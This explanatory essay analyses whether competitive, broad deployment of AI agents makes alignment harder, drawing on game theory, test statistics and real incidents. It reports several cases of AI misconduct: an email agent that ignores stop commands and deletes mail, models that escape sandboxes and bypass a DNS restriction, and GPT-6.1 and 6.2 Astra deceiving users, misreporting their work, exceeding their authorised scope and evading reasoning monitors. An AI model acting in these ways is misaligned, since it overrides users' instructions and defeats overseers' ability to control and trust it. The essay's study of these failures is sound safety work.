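# Early, broad deployment of AI agents and the difficulty of alignment

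## The claim and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. A user can ask an agent to book a trip, fix a program or clear a backlog of email, and it will open the web pages, run the commands and send the messages itself. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend and within acceptable limits. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a scientific meeting in May 2026, lists the growing deployment of autonomous agents as one of the past year's key changes in AI risk, and notes that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users.

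Some people who worry about AI risk argue that the way companies release agents makes alignment harder. Companies compete, so they release agents early, to very many people and with wide powers to act, before anyone has shown that the agents behave reliably. The main reply is that releasing successive systems and learning from each (iterative deployment) reveals failures that laboratory testing would miss.

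### One assistant in three designs

A company could offer an email assistant in three ways. A *summariser* goes to 100 testers, reads their mail and writes each of them a digest every morning. A *drafter* goes to a million people and also writes replies, which stay in a folder until the user sends them. A *full agent* goes to a billion people and sends the replies, buys things and deletes mail without asking. The same model, meaning the trained network that reads and writes, could run all three.

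Only the full agent plainly fits the definition of an agent, though the boundary is not sharp. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the less the user has to specify, the more directly it affects the world without a person in between, the more it behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. On the billion users, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, but this figure covers AI systems of every kind, not only agents.

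Deployment means putting a system into use by real people, so each design is a different deployment of the same model. Permissions are what the system is technically able to do for its user. The summariser can only read, while the full agent can also send, spend and delete. Instructions don't change permissions, so an assistant that is able to delete mail still has permission to do so even if it has been told never to.

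Operating conditions are all the users, inputs, tools and situations across which a system has to behave acceptably. For the summariser, they might be limited to office mail in one or two languages. For the full agent, they include court summonses, threats from a former partner, accounts shared by a family, inboxes with 200,000 unread messages, and mail in languages none of its developers can read.

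Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) labels the training distribution p₀ and the distribution in use p*. It asks that a system often perform well on p* and also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The paper notes that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did poorly on noisy ones, and were often highly confident in their wrong answers. An email assistant with the same fault would file an unfamiliar legal notice as junk without signalling any doubt.

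Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system behaves acceptably across repeated runs and changed conditions, rather than how well it performs at its best or on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, using "safety" narrowly to mean a limit on how bad failures are. They measure consistency by running a task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two assistants that each handle 80% of mail correctly can therefore differ in consistency. One that mishandles the same fifth of messages every time scores 1, and its user can learn to handle those messages personally. One that has a one-in-five chance of mishandling any message scores 0.36,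 and its user has to check everything.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, took something close to the step from a small trial to a full agent. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Yue had tried an OpenClaw agent, which runs on the user's own computer, in a test inbox for weeks before she connected it to her real one. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. In an explanation that Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Between 6:01 and 6:03 in the evening she sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept issuing commands to clear old mail, and she ran to the computer.

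Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that it attempted to delete emails. All the accounts rely on Yue's own posts. The agent had permission to delete emails, its operating conditions changed only in size, and the safeguard was a sentence in the conversation, with no technical limit to enforce it.

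Whether the lost instruction counts as a failure of alignment depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues treat unreliability and loss of control in separate sections of their chapter on risks, and keep "misaligned" for systems with a propensity to act against what people intend. Someone who follows that usage could call the lost instruction an ordinary engineering fault. Under the broader definition used here, it is a failure of alignment, because neither the user nor, presumably, the developer intended the outcome. The broader definition suits an argument about harm in use, but it also covers forgotten instructions and clumsy tool use, which are only weak evidence about whether some future system will pursue goals of its own. A reader who cares mainly about that danger should give such evidence less weight.

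### The argument in five premises

1. Competition brings release forward. A company that holds its email assistant back for another six months of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not.
2. Large user bases bring rare and unfamiliar situations. A billion inboxes contain things that 100 testers never receive.
3. Open access brings adversaries. Anyone can send mail to a user of the assistant, and some people will write messages that carry hidden instructions for it (prompt injection).
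4. Permissions turn errors into real consequences. A mistaken summary misleads one reader, whereas a mistaken payment leaves the account.
5. These demands arrive together, so alignment has to meet a higher standard sooner.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims of fact, and each can be true or false without the others. Premise 5 is partly an inference from them and partly a further factual claim that the same products face all the demands at once. A company could avoid this by offering the summariser to a billion people or the full agent to 100 volunteers.

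Most of this argument predates agent products. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, cases where a deployed system did something harmful that its designer did not intend. They expected growing autonomy to amplify the problem. They argued that a system that only outputs recommendations has limited potential for harm, while one with direct control over something like an industrial process can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. This is nearly the whole premise about permissions. Their taxonomy sorts accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong, so the decision to release a system has no obvious place in it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the problems with real cases to look for what such frameworks miss.

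Chan and colleagues made the commercial part of the argument. A less agentic system by definition needs more human work, so a firm that deploys more agentic systems than its competitors would probably earn more. They expected the remaining technical barriers to be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy". They considered the objection that firms would avoid systems that do not work, but answered that hype and heavy investment outweigh it. That answer was a forecast and is not settled, since Bengio and colleagues report that unreliability still hampers the deployment of agents in many contexts.

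Bengio and colleagues write that people have fewer chances to intervene before an agent's error does harm, because an agent acts on other systems itself, while a chatbot produces text that a person can review first. Yue was watching her agent and could type, but that did not help. A bad reply from the drafter sits in a folder until somebody reads it, whereas the recipient is the first person to read one from the full agent.

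### A sum for keeping track

A piece of bookkeeping makes it easier to see what each premise contributes. It is an aid to following the argument and nobody's published result:

**expected harm = Σ f(s) × p(s) × h(s), summed over all situations s, and kept below a tolerance T**

Here f(s) is how often situation s occurs in a day, p(s) is the chance that the system fails in it, and h(s) is the harm if it does. A failure is any behaviour outside what developers and users intend and accept, whatever the cause.

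Suppose, for illustration, that every user receives 50 messages a day, that one message in ten million is a genuine tax demand that looks exactly like a scam, and that the assistant misjudges such a demand once in 100 times. A group of 100 testers receives 5,000 messages a day in total, and so would see about one of these demands every five and a half years. A million users would see five a day, with one misjudgement every 20 days. A billion users would see 5,000 a day, with 50 misjudgements. These cases differ only in f(s). The harm from a misjudgement depends on the assistant's design. The summariser leaves a line out of the digest, the drafter proposes a rude reply that the user can discard, and the full agent deletes the demand, after which the user may owe a penalty.

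| Premise | What it changes in the sum |
|---|---|
| Competition | None of the factors. It moves forward the date by which the sum has to be below T, so p(s) stands wherever the developer has got it by then. |
| Large user base | f(s) rises everywhere, and situations enter the sum that the developer never tested, where p(s) is probably higher. |
| Adversaries | f(s) rises in the situations where p(s) and h(s) are already high. |
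| Permissions | h(s) rises, because a failure now takes effect outside the conversation. |
| All together | The factors multiply. Ten times the frequency and ten times the harm make a hundred times the expected harm. |

The row on adversaries describes a different kind of change from growth. Ordinary users run into a weak spot only by chance, but an attacker looks for one and keeps returning to it, so a failure that was one in a million in testing can happen daily.

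Rabanser and colleagues use a measure similar to the sum. Their safety score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They take this formulation of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). But the score averages over a list of benchmark tasks, so the weight of each situation depends on which tasks are on the list, and they leave adversarial attacks and value alignment out of scope. Their severity scale stops at 1.0 for "high", so it can't show that one serious failure is a thousand times worse than another. They do keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

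The same worry applies to the sum. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. A developer who estimates expected harm from the failures seen so far may therefore get a low figure for a long time, because the most severe failures have not yet happened. An expected value also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. If a billion people use one model, they are all exposed to its faults, and a bad update would raise p(s) for every one of them on the same day.

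The argument tends to leave the tolerance, T, vague. If T is a fixed total for society, the average harm per user has to fall a thousandfold when the number of users grows from a million to a billion. If T is an amount per user, as it is when people judge whether a car is safe enough to drive, growth alone doesn't require the average harm to fall, since the benefits have grown as well. The premise about large user bases then has to rest on the unfamiliar situations that new users bring, and on harms that fall on outsiders or strike everyone together. I would guess that the per-user reading seems right to most people for a botched newsletter subscription but wrong for an attack that spreads from inbox to inbox.

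### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that early, broad deployment makes alignment harder can mean that the problem is larger, that there is less time to solve it, or that failure does more harm. People often conflate these, but each can occur without the others. A chatbot with a billion users and no tools poses a large problem, but most single errors do little harm. An agent that handles payments for one firm meets a narrow range of situations, but an error in any of them can be expensive. If a rival's launch leads the makers of a spell-checker to release it in January instead of March, they lose two months of work on it, but the problem is no larger and failure is no more harmful.

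Evidence for one meaning is therefore not evidence for the others. Yue's inbox shows a harmful failure and, to some extent, a larger problem, since it held more mail than the test did, but it has no bearing on whether competition shortened anybody's testing. A study of release dates could show that launches were hurried without showing whether the hurry hurt anyone. The remedies also differ. A larger problem requires wider testing and sturdier training, while lost time requires delay, or an agreement among rivals to delay. The remedy for harmful failure can be as simple as a bin that keeps deleted mail for 30 days.

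More harmful failures make the technical problem harder, but only by lowering the failure rate that can be tolerated. If h(s) rises tenfold and T stays the same, p(s) has to fall to a tenth of its previous value, even though the model has not become worse. How much extra work that takes is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be trivial, since Bengio and colleagues found that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

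### What belongs to the model and what to the deployment

Some of the difficulty comes from the model. If it tends to misread sarcasm or lose track of instructions in long sessions, it will do so in both the summariser and the full agent. The rest comes from how the company chose to use the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this separation by describing the same agent at five levels of autonomy, with the model, tools, computer and user's request held fixed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the separation into a procedure for organisations. They assess what an agent can do on one scale, then use that assessment as one input when deciding, on a second scale, what the agent is allowed to do.

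Writers on much larger dangers make a similar distinction. Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of human control requires capable systems, a propensity in those systems to use their capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the setting is and on what the system can access and is authorized to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists competitive deployment as a pathway to catastrophe separate from misalignment in an autonomous system, because that pathway may depend more on incentives and deployment decisions than on the system itself.

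In practice, autonomy and capability are hard to separate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, but that there is no standard way to measure it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which conflates the two. Chan and colleagues also warn that general improvements in capability can produce agency even when designers do not intend it. And a company that plans to sell the full agent will presumably train its model for long stretches of unsupervised work, so the choice of deployment also affects the model itself.

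The distinction is still useful despite these complications because it shows where a remedy is available now. Nobody knows how to remove every fault from a model, but a company can immediately remove an agent's ability to delete things. It can also limit the full agent to 100 testers for another year, if it can afford to wait while its rivals sell theirs.

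## Does competition bring agents to market before they are reliable?

The premise about competition is that companies release agents sooner because rivals are about to do the same, and that the agents would have been more reliable with the extra months of development. Game theory explains how this could happen even if nobody at any company wants it.

### Two firms and a release date

Suppose two firms have each built the full agent, the email assistant that acts without asking. Each can ship it now or spend six more months testing it. The numbers show each firm's gain, with firm A's first.

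| | B waits | B ships now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A ships now** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by shipping whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both ship and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

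The result depends on the numbers, which fit a market only if three conditions hold. First, being first has to be worth a lot. This is plausible if people who have connected an assistant to their mail, calendar and bank are reluctant to set up another one, and less plausible if switching takes five minutes. Second, arriving late has to be worse for a firm than sharing the market with an equally unready rival. Third, the six months have to improve the agent, since otherwise the firms lose nothing by both shipping early. People who think laboratories can't find the important failures dispute this third condition.

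The trap also requires that firms escape most of the cost of the damage. Suppose lawsuits and angry customers cost an early shipper x. If x is above 2, waiting is better whatever the rival does. If x is between 1 and 2, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one ships first and the other waits. The original trap remains only if x is below 1.

Repetition also encourages waiting, because AI companies release several models a year. A firm could wait on each release until its rival ships early, then ship all its own later models early. Shipping early would then gain a firm 2 once and lose it 1 on every later release, so waiting is worthwhile if each firm values the next release at least two-thirds as much as the present one. But each firm has to be able to check that the other spent the six months testing.

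Real firms choose how much to test, not just whether to wait. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of safety. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner picked. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks counts for more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind can be only about as cautious as its lead allows if it is to finish first.

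Their model assumes that the first AI is so powerful that only first place matters. In the market for email assistants, the second firm to launch can still sell plenty, so the size of the effect in the model probably doesn't carry over to ordinary agent products.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help companies avoid the trap. Four correspond to entries in the table: cooperation is easier when both firms gain more from waiting together (the 3), lose less by waiting alone (the 1), gain less by shipping alone (the 5), or lose more when both ship (the 2). The fifth is trust that the other firm will wait. The paper also notes that markets, liability law and regulation normally give companies reasons to make safe products, so this kind of dilemma arises where those reasons are weak.

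### Launches timed to rivals

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot, one day after Google had announced a chatbot of its own. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know his company had made Google "dance". Within ten days, users had published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them, and the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had published one in which it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions confused the model, and limited users to five turns per session. In April, the *New York Times* reported that a Microsoft executive had written in an internal email that it was a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

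Bing fits both parts of the premise fairly well, since Microsoft aimed the launch at a rival and the product misbehaved in ordinary use. However, Bing was a chatbot that could search and write but couldn't act on anyone's accounts, and Microsoft dealt with the worst of the trouble in days by capping the length of conversations.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing people inside OpenAI, that staff had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had been given six months with GPT-4 but only days with newer models, and that some had less than a week with o3, a model that could use tools. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the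 newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

In December 2025, OpenAI appears to have brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 in response to Google's launch of Gemini 3 the month before. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* describes how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused projects outside the core business after Google's launch and redirected teams to the company's models. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's performance metrics less than the company had feared. The article gives no details about testing, so it does not show that OpenAI tested the model less because of the earlier release.

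OpenAI says its tests are shorter because automation has made them more efficient. Four days after the *Financial Times* story, it published its policy on the most severe dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that the company can now release better models "more often than ever" and needs evaluations that keep up with that pace. Automated tests may well find in a day what used to take a person a month. But the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that some findings depend on people having time to think of new things to try. Settling how much the shorter tests reduced reliability would require comparing the same model after a short test and a long one, and nobody has published such a comparison.

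### What the companies wrote into their policies

Under the same framework, if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done so. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Finally, it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, which OpenAI says is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

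That last condition would keep two firms that both followed the rule from driving each other's safeguards down, because neither could lower its own to the other's level. How far safeguards could fall would depend on the least careful firm in the market. The condition about overall risk is weaker. Once one dangerous system is in public hands, several firms in a row could each honestly conclude that their own release would add relatively little risk, while the total grew.

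Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, changed its policy more directly. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Semafor* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* can be only as careful as its lead allows.

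Both policies concern extreme dangers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far more serious than wrongly deleting a tax demand. A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards also doesn't show that it has done so. Still, the policies are unusually direct evidence about motives, because companies rarely state in writing that their own caution depends on how careful their competitors are.

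### What developers of agents put first

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on the risks of an agent for users. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. They then took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

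The developers ranked risks roughly by how much they threatened business success. They treated a risk as urgent when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, its safe operation in production or a client's needs. They gave lower priority to harms less directly tied to the product, such as job losses or loss of privacy for users. They hesitated to adopt safeguards that reduced the product's value, conflicted with the development timeline or seemed to them to be someone else's responsibility.

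Nineteen of the 35 worried about inaccuracy, the most common concern, because an agent's errors compound over many steps. Ten worried about damage to the systems an agent connects to, and one said a security team had flagged their agent for trying to find and delete a root folder. Eight worried that agents would break the rules developers had written for them. Teams mostly controlled these risks by removing some of the autonomy that made the agent attractive, and they had no reliable way to measure whether the controls worked.

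This is some evidence that deadlines and sales influence what gets fixed. But it comes from a single company, and from people who had already worked on risk, so other teams may do worse. Lee and colleagues also did not trace the deadlines to competitors. The ranking partly counts against the idea that competition brings agents to market before they are reliable, because accuracy came near the top for commercial reasons. Competition seems to push developers towards reliability that customers notice, and to leave them less reason to work on harms to other people.

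### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026 while its rivals carried on. The Insider links the first pause to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Axios* reported in August that this pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to train offline bypassed a restriction on DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most powerful models, along with any use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI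 Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of eleven days for the pause, but KQED reports that the company decided to pause on 25 September, which would make it six. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems. It also took the models off the live internet and gave them stored copies of web pages to practise on, according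 to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. In late October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

In the two-firm game, a firm that stops alone gets the worst outcome in the table. OpenAI stopped anyway, so either its possible outcomes were different or its leaders weren't deciding in the way the game assumes. The incidents were public and lawmakers were pressing the company, so continuing had probably become less attractive. Stopping also did limited harm to the company, since the pause lasted eleven days, compared with six months in the example, and a pause in training removes no product from sale.

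### The model that OpenAI held back

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the premise, because OpenAI withheld a product it had planned to release. It had meant to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, where it would do harder work with less human help, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to users.

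Mint reports that the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but that OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and ensuring it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. A customer comparing two agents will quickly notice if one gives up. An agent that finishes the job by exceeding its permission may look better until something goes wrong, so competition could easily reward this fault.

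OpenAI stayed in the market while it worked on the problem. On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots" to the GPT-6 Astra system card, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). It describes dots as always-on agents built to handle everything. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that release reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI could therefore hold back 6.1 and still sell an agent that had done better on its own tests, which cost it less than having nothing to sell.

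The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived 50 days later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates its launch, alongside a cheaper model called Sol, to 17 November. Developers could also buy access at prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reserved the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests for a smaller group that it approves separately. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and that the two companies were in a "heated battle" for business customers.

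OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports mixed alignment results, and the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. They also resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

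OpenAI had shelved 6.1 for exceeding its scope and misreporting its work. 6.2 seems to be back at roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra on staying within scope, but it was still worse on misreporting, and OpenAI released it anyway. The omissions in 6.2 may be much milder than the deception in 6.1, but the comparisons that thezvi quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much 6.2 improved on 6.1. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

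The episode therefore suggests that a company in a close race can refuse to ship an agent that fails its tests, at least for seven weeks and with a good substitute on sale. The company may still accept some of the same kind of fault in the next version it ships.

### Would a firm without rivals have waited?

All the evidence for the premise so far consists of early releases by companies that had rivals. A company without rivals might have released early too, because every month of delay costs it income. If somebody else bears the harm, a sole supplier might gain 5 by shipping now and 3 by waiting, so it would ship now. It might also believe that release is good for safety, as OpenAI does under its policy of iterative deployment. An early release is equally consistent with pressure from rivals, the wish for earlier income, and the belief that release improves safety.

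One way to separate them is to see whether release dates change when a rival acts. The Bing and GPT-4o launches both fell within a day of a Google event, but a company can shift an announcement by a day for publicity without cutting any testing. The "code red" before GPT-5.2 is better evidence, because Altman reassigned staff as well as changing a date. Another way is to compare periods. OpenAI gave GPT-4's testers months when it had few serious competitors, and gave later testers days when it had several. The premise predicts this, but automated testing improved over the same years and models came out more often, so each one may have needed less new testing than GPT-4 did.

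Competition probably brings some releases forward by weeks or months. It is harder to show that this makes the released agents much less reliable. The best-documented cases of hurry involve chatbots and general models, and in the clearest case of an agent model failing a test, the company withheld the model.

The right remedy depends on whether the other motives matter too. An agreement among rivals to wait would remove the fear of losing customers, but it would not stop a firm that wants the revenue or sincerely thinks that deployment helps. Rai notes that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both joined calls for a slower pace of development in September 2026. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that such statements help to the extent that they create trust, which requires each company to be able to check what the other is doing. Unlike an agreement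 among rivals, a rule that makes firms pay for the damage their agents cause also works on a monopolist.

### Slow adoption where errors are costly

People may not start using an agent as soon as it is released. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI spreads through an economy much more slowly than new methods are invented, and most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Hospitals, banks and courts have to test a tool in their own setting, adapt their work to it and satisfy regulators, which can take decades. If this is right, a hurried launch does limited harm, because the customers with the most to lose will not hand over important work until they have evidence that the agent is reliable. Bengio and colleagues' finding that unreliability still holds agents back fits this account.

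Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been common in the history of industry, with steamboats and meatpacking among their examples. They say these races happen because firms can push the costs of poor safety onto others. Regulation that made the firms bear those costs ended the races. In the two-firm game, such regulation amounts to raising x above 2.

One of their own examples shows that buyers are not always cautious. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers evaluated the tool at one hospital system, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Hundreds of hospitals, all professional buyers in a regulated field, had adopted it before anyone outside the company published a thorough evaluation.

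Private users have even less protection of this kind. Summer Yue, who had more expertise than almost any other customer, didn't need a purchasing department's approval to connect an agent to her inbox. People with overfull inboxes will mostly notice the hours an assistant saves, and may not find out how much harm a mistake can do until one happens. Slow adoption therefore probably protects hospitals and banks better than it protects the general public, because a single launch can put the same agent into millions of people's inboxes within weeks.

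## Very large user bases: rare failures and unfamiliar situations

A company that tests its email assistant on 100,000 messages and finds no serious mistakes has good evidence that serious mistakes are rare. It has much weaker evidence that they are rare enough for a billion users, and almost none about kinds of messages the test didn't include. The premise about large user bases depends on both gaps in the evidence.

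### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of all requests, and testers try n requests that they pick independently from real use. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

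**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", n independent tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If the assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users and each makes ten requests, it handles 12 billion requests a week, and the test result is compatible with up to 360,000 failures a week. The true number could also be zero, because this is an upper bound and not an estimate. Lowering the bound to one failure a week would take 36 billion tests without a failure, as many requests as the assistant handles in three weeks.

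Testers can learn far more about how an assistant handles a rare situation if they have thought of it in advance. In the earlier example, one message in ten million was a genuine tax demand that looked like a scam, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would probably contain none. But testers could write 3,000 such demands themselves. If the assistant handled them all correctly, and they resembled real ones, it would probably misjudge fewer than one in 1,000 such demands, or less than one in ten billion of all messages. The limit set by the rule of three is therefore most troubling for situations that nobody has thought to test.

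One good answer to a request also doesn't show that the next will be good, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it chose words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so with 10,000 answers per request, even rare mistakes by the judge would inflate these figures.

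They also found a way to measure such rare answers with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition needs. They altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then corrected the count for the alteration. The results matched those of plain repetition. But ordinary rewording of a prompt, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

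### When the tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will ask. Suppose that one real request in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and that the assistant fails on half of these. It would then fail 600,000 times a week, well above the calculated ceiling of 360,000. Running ten times as many tests of the old kind would lower that ceiling to 36,000, but the assistant would still fail 600,000 times a week.

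Developers can also break the assumption by reusing tests. If they fix every failure that a test set exposes and then run it again, a clean result shows only that they fixed those failures, not how the assistant would do on a fresh sample. The test messages also need to be independent, since 100,000 slight variations on 50 messages provide hardly more evidence than the original 50.

The mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests built around cases that existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests are useful for finding and comparing weaknesses, but multiplying their error rates by the number of users does not give a valid count of failures.

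### Forecasting the worst request

A normal test records only whether each answer was acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that any single answer to that request will show a given behaviour. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing an unacceptable answer will almost certainly pass a normal test, but it is more worrying than a request with a one in a billion chance.

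Much of the danger in use comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go as the number of requests grows. They rely on extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distribution, whatever the sample's own distribution. They assume that the relevant family is the Gumbel, convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), and use the fact that the upper tail then follows a straight line:

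**log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b**

Here S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of n requests, they extend the line to the score that only one request in n exceeds.

Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 test requests produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 produces one once in 100 attempts (10⁻²). The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent. If the trend holds, each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the worst of 10,000 requests would produce a harmful answer once in ten attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in three. A developer could therefore predict that some user's request will regularly produce harmful answers, even though no test request did so more than once in 100 attempts.

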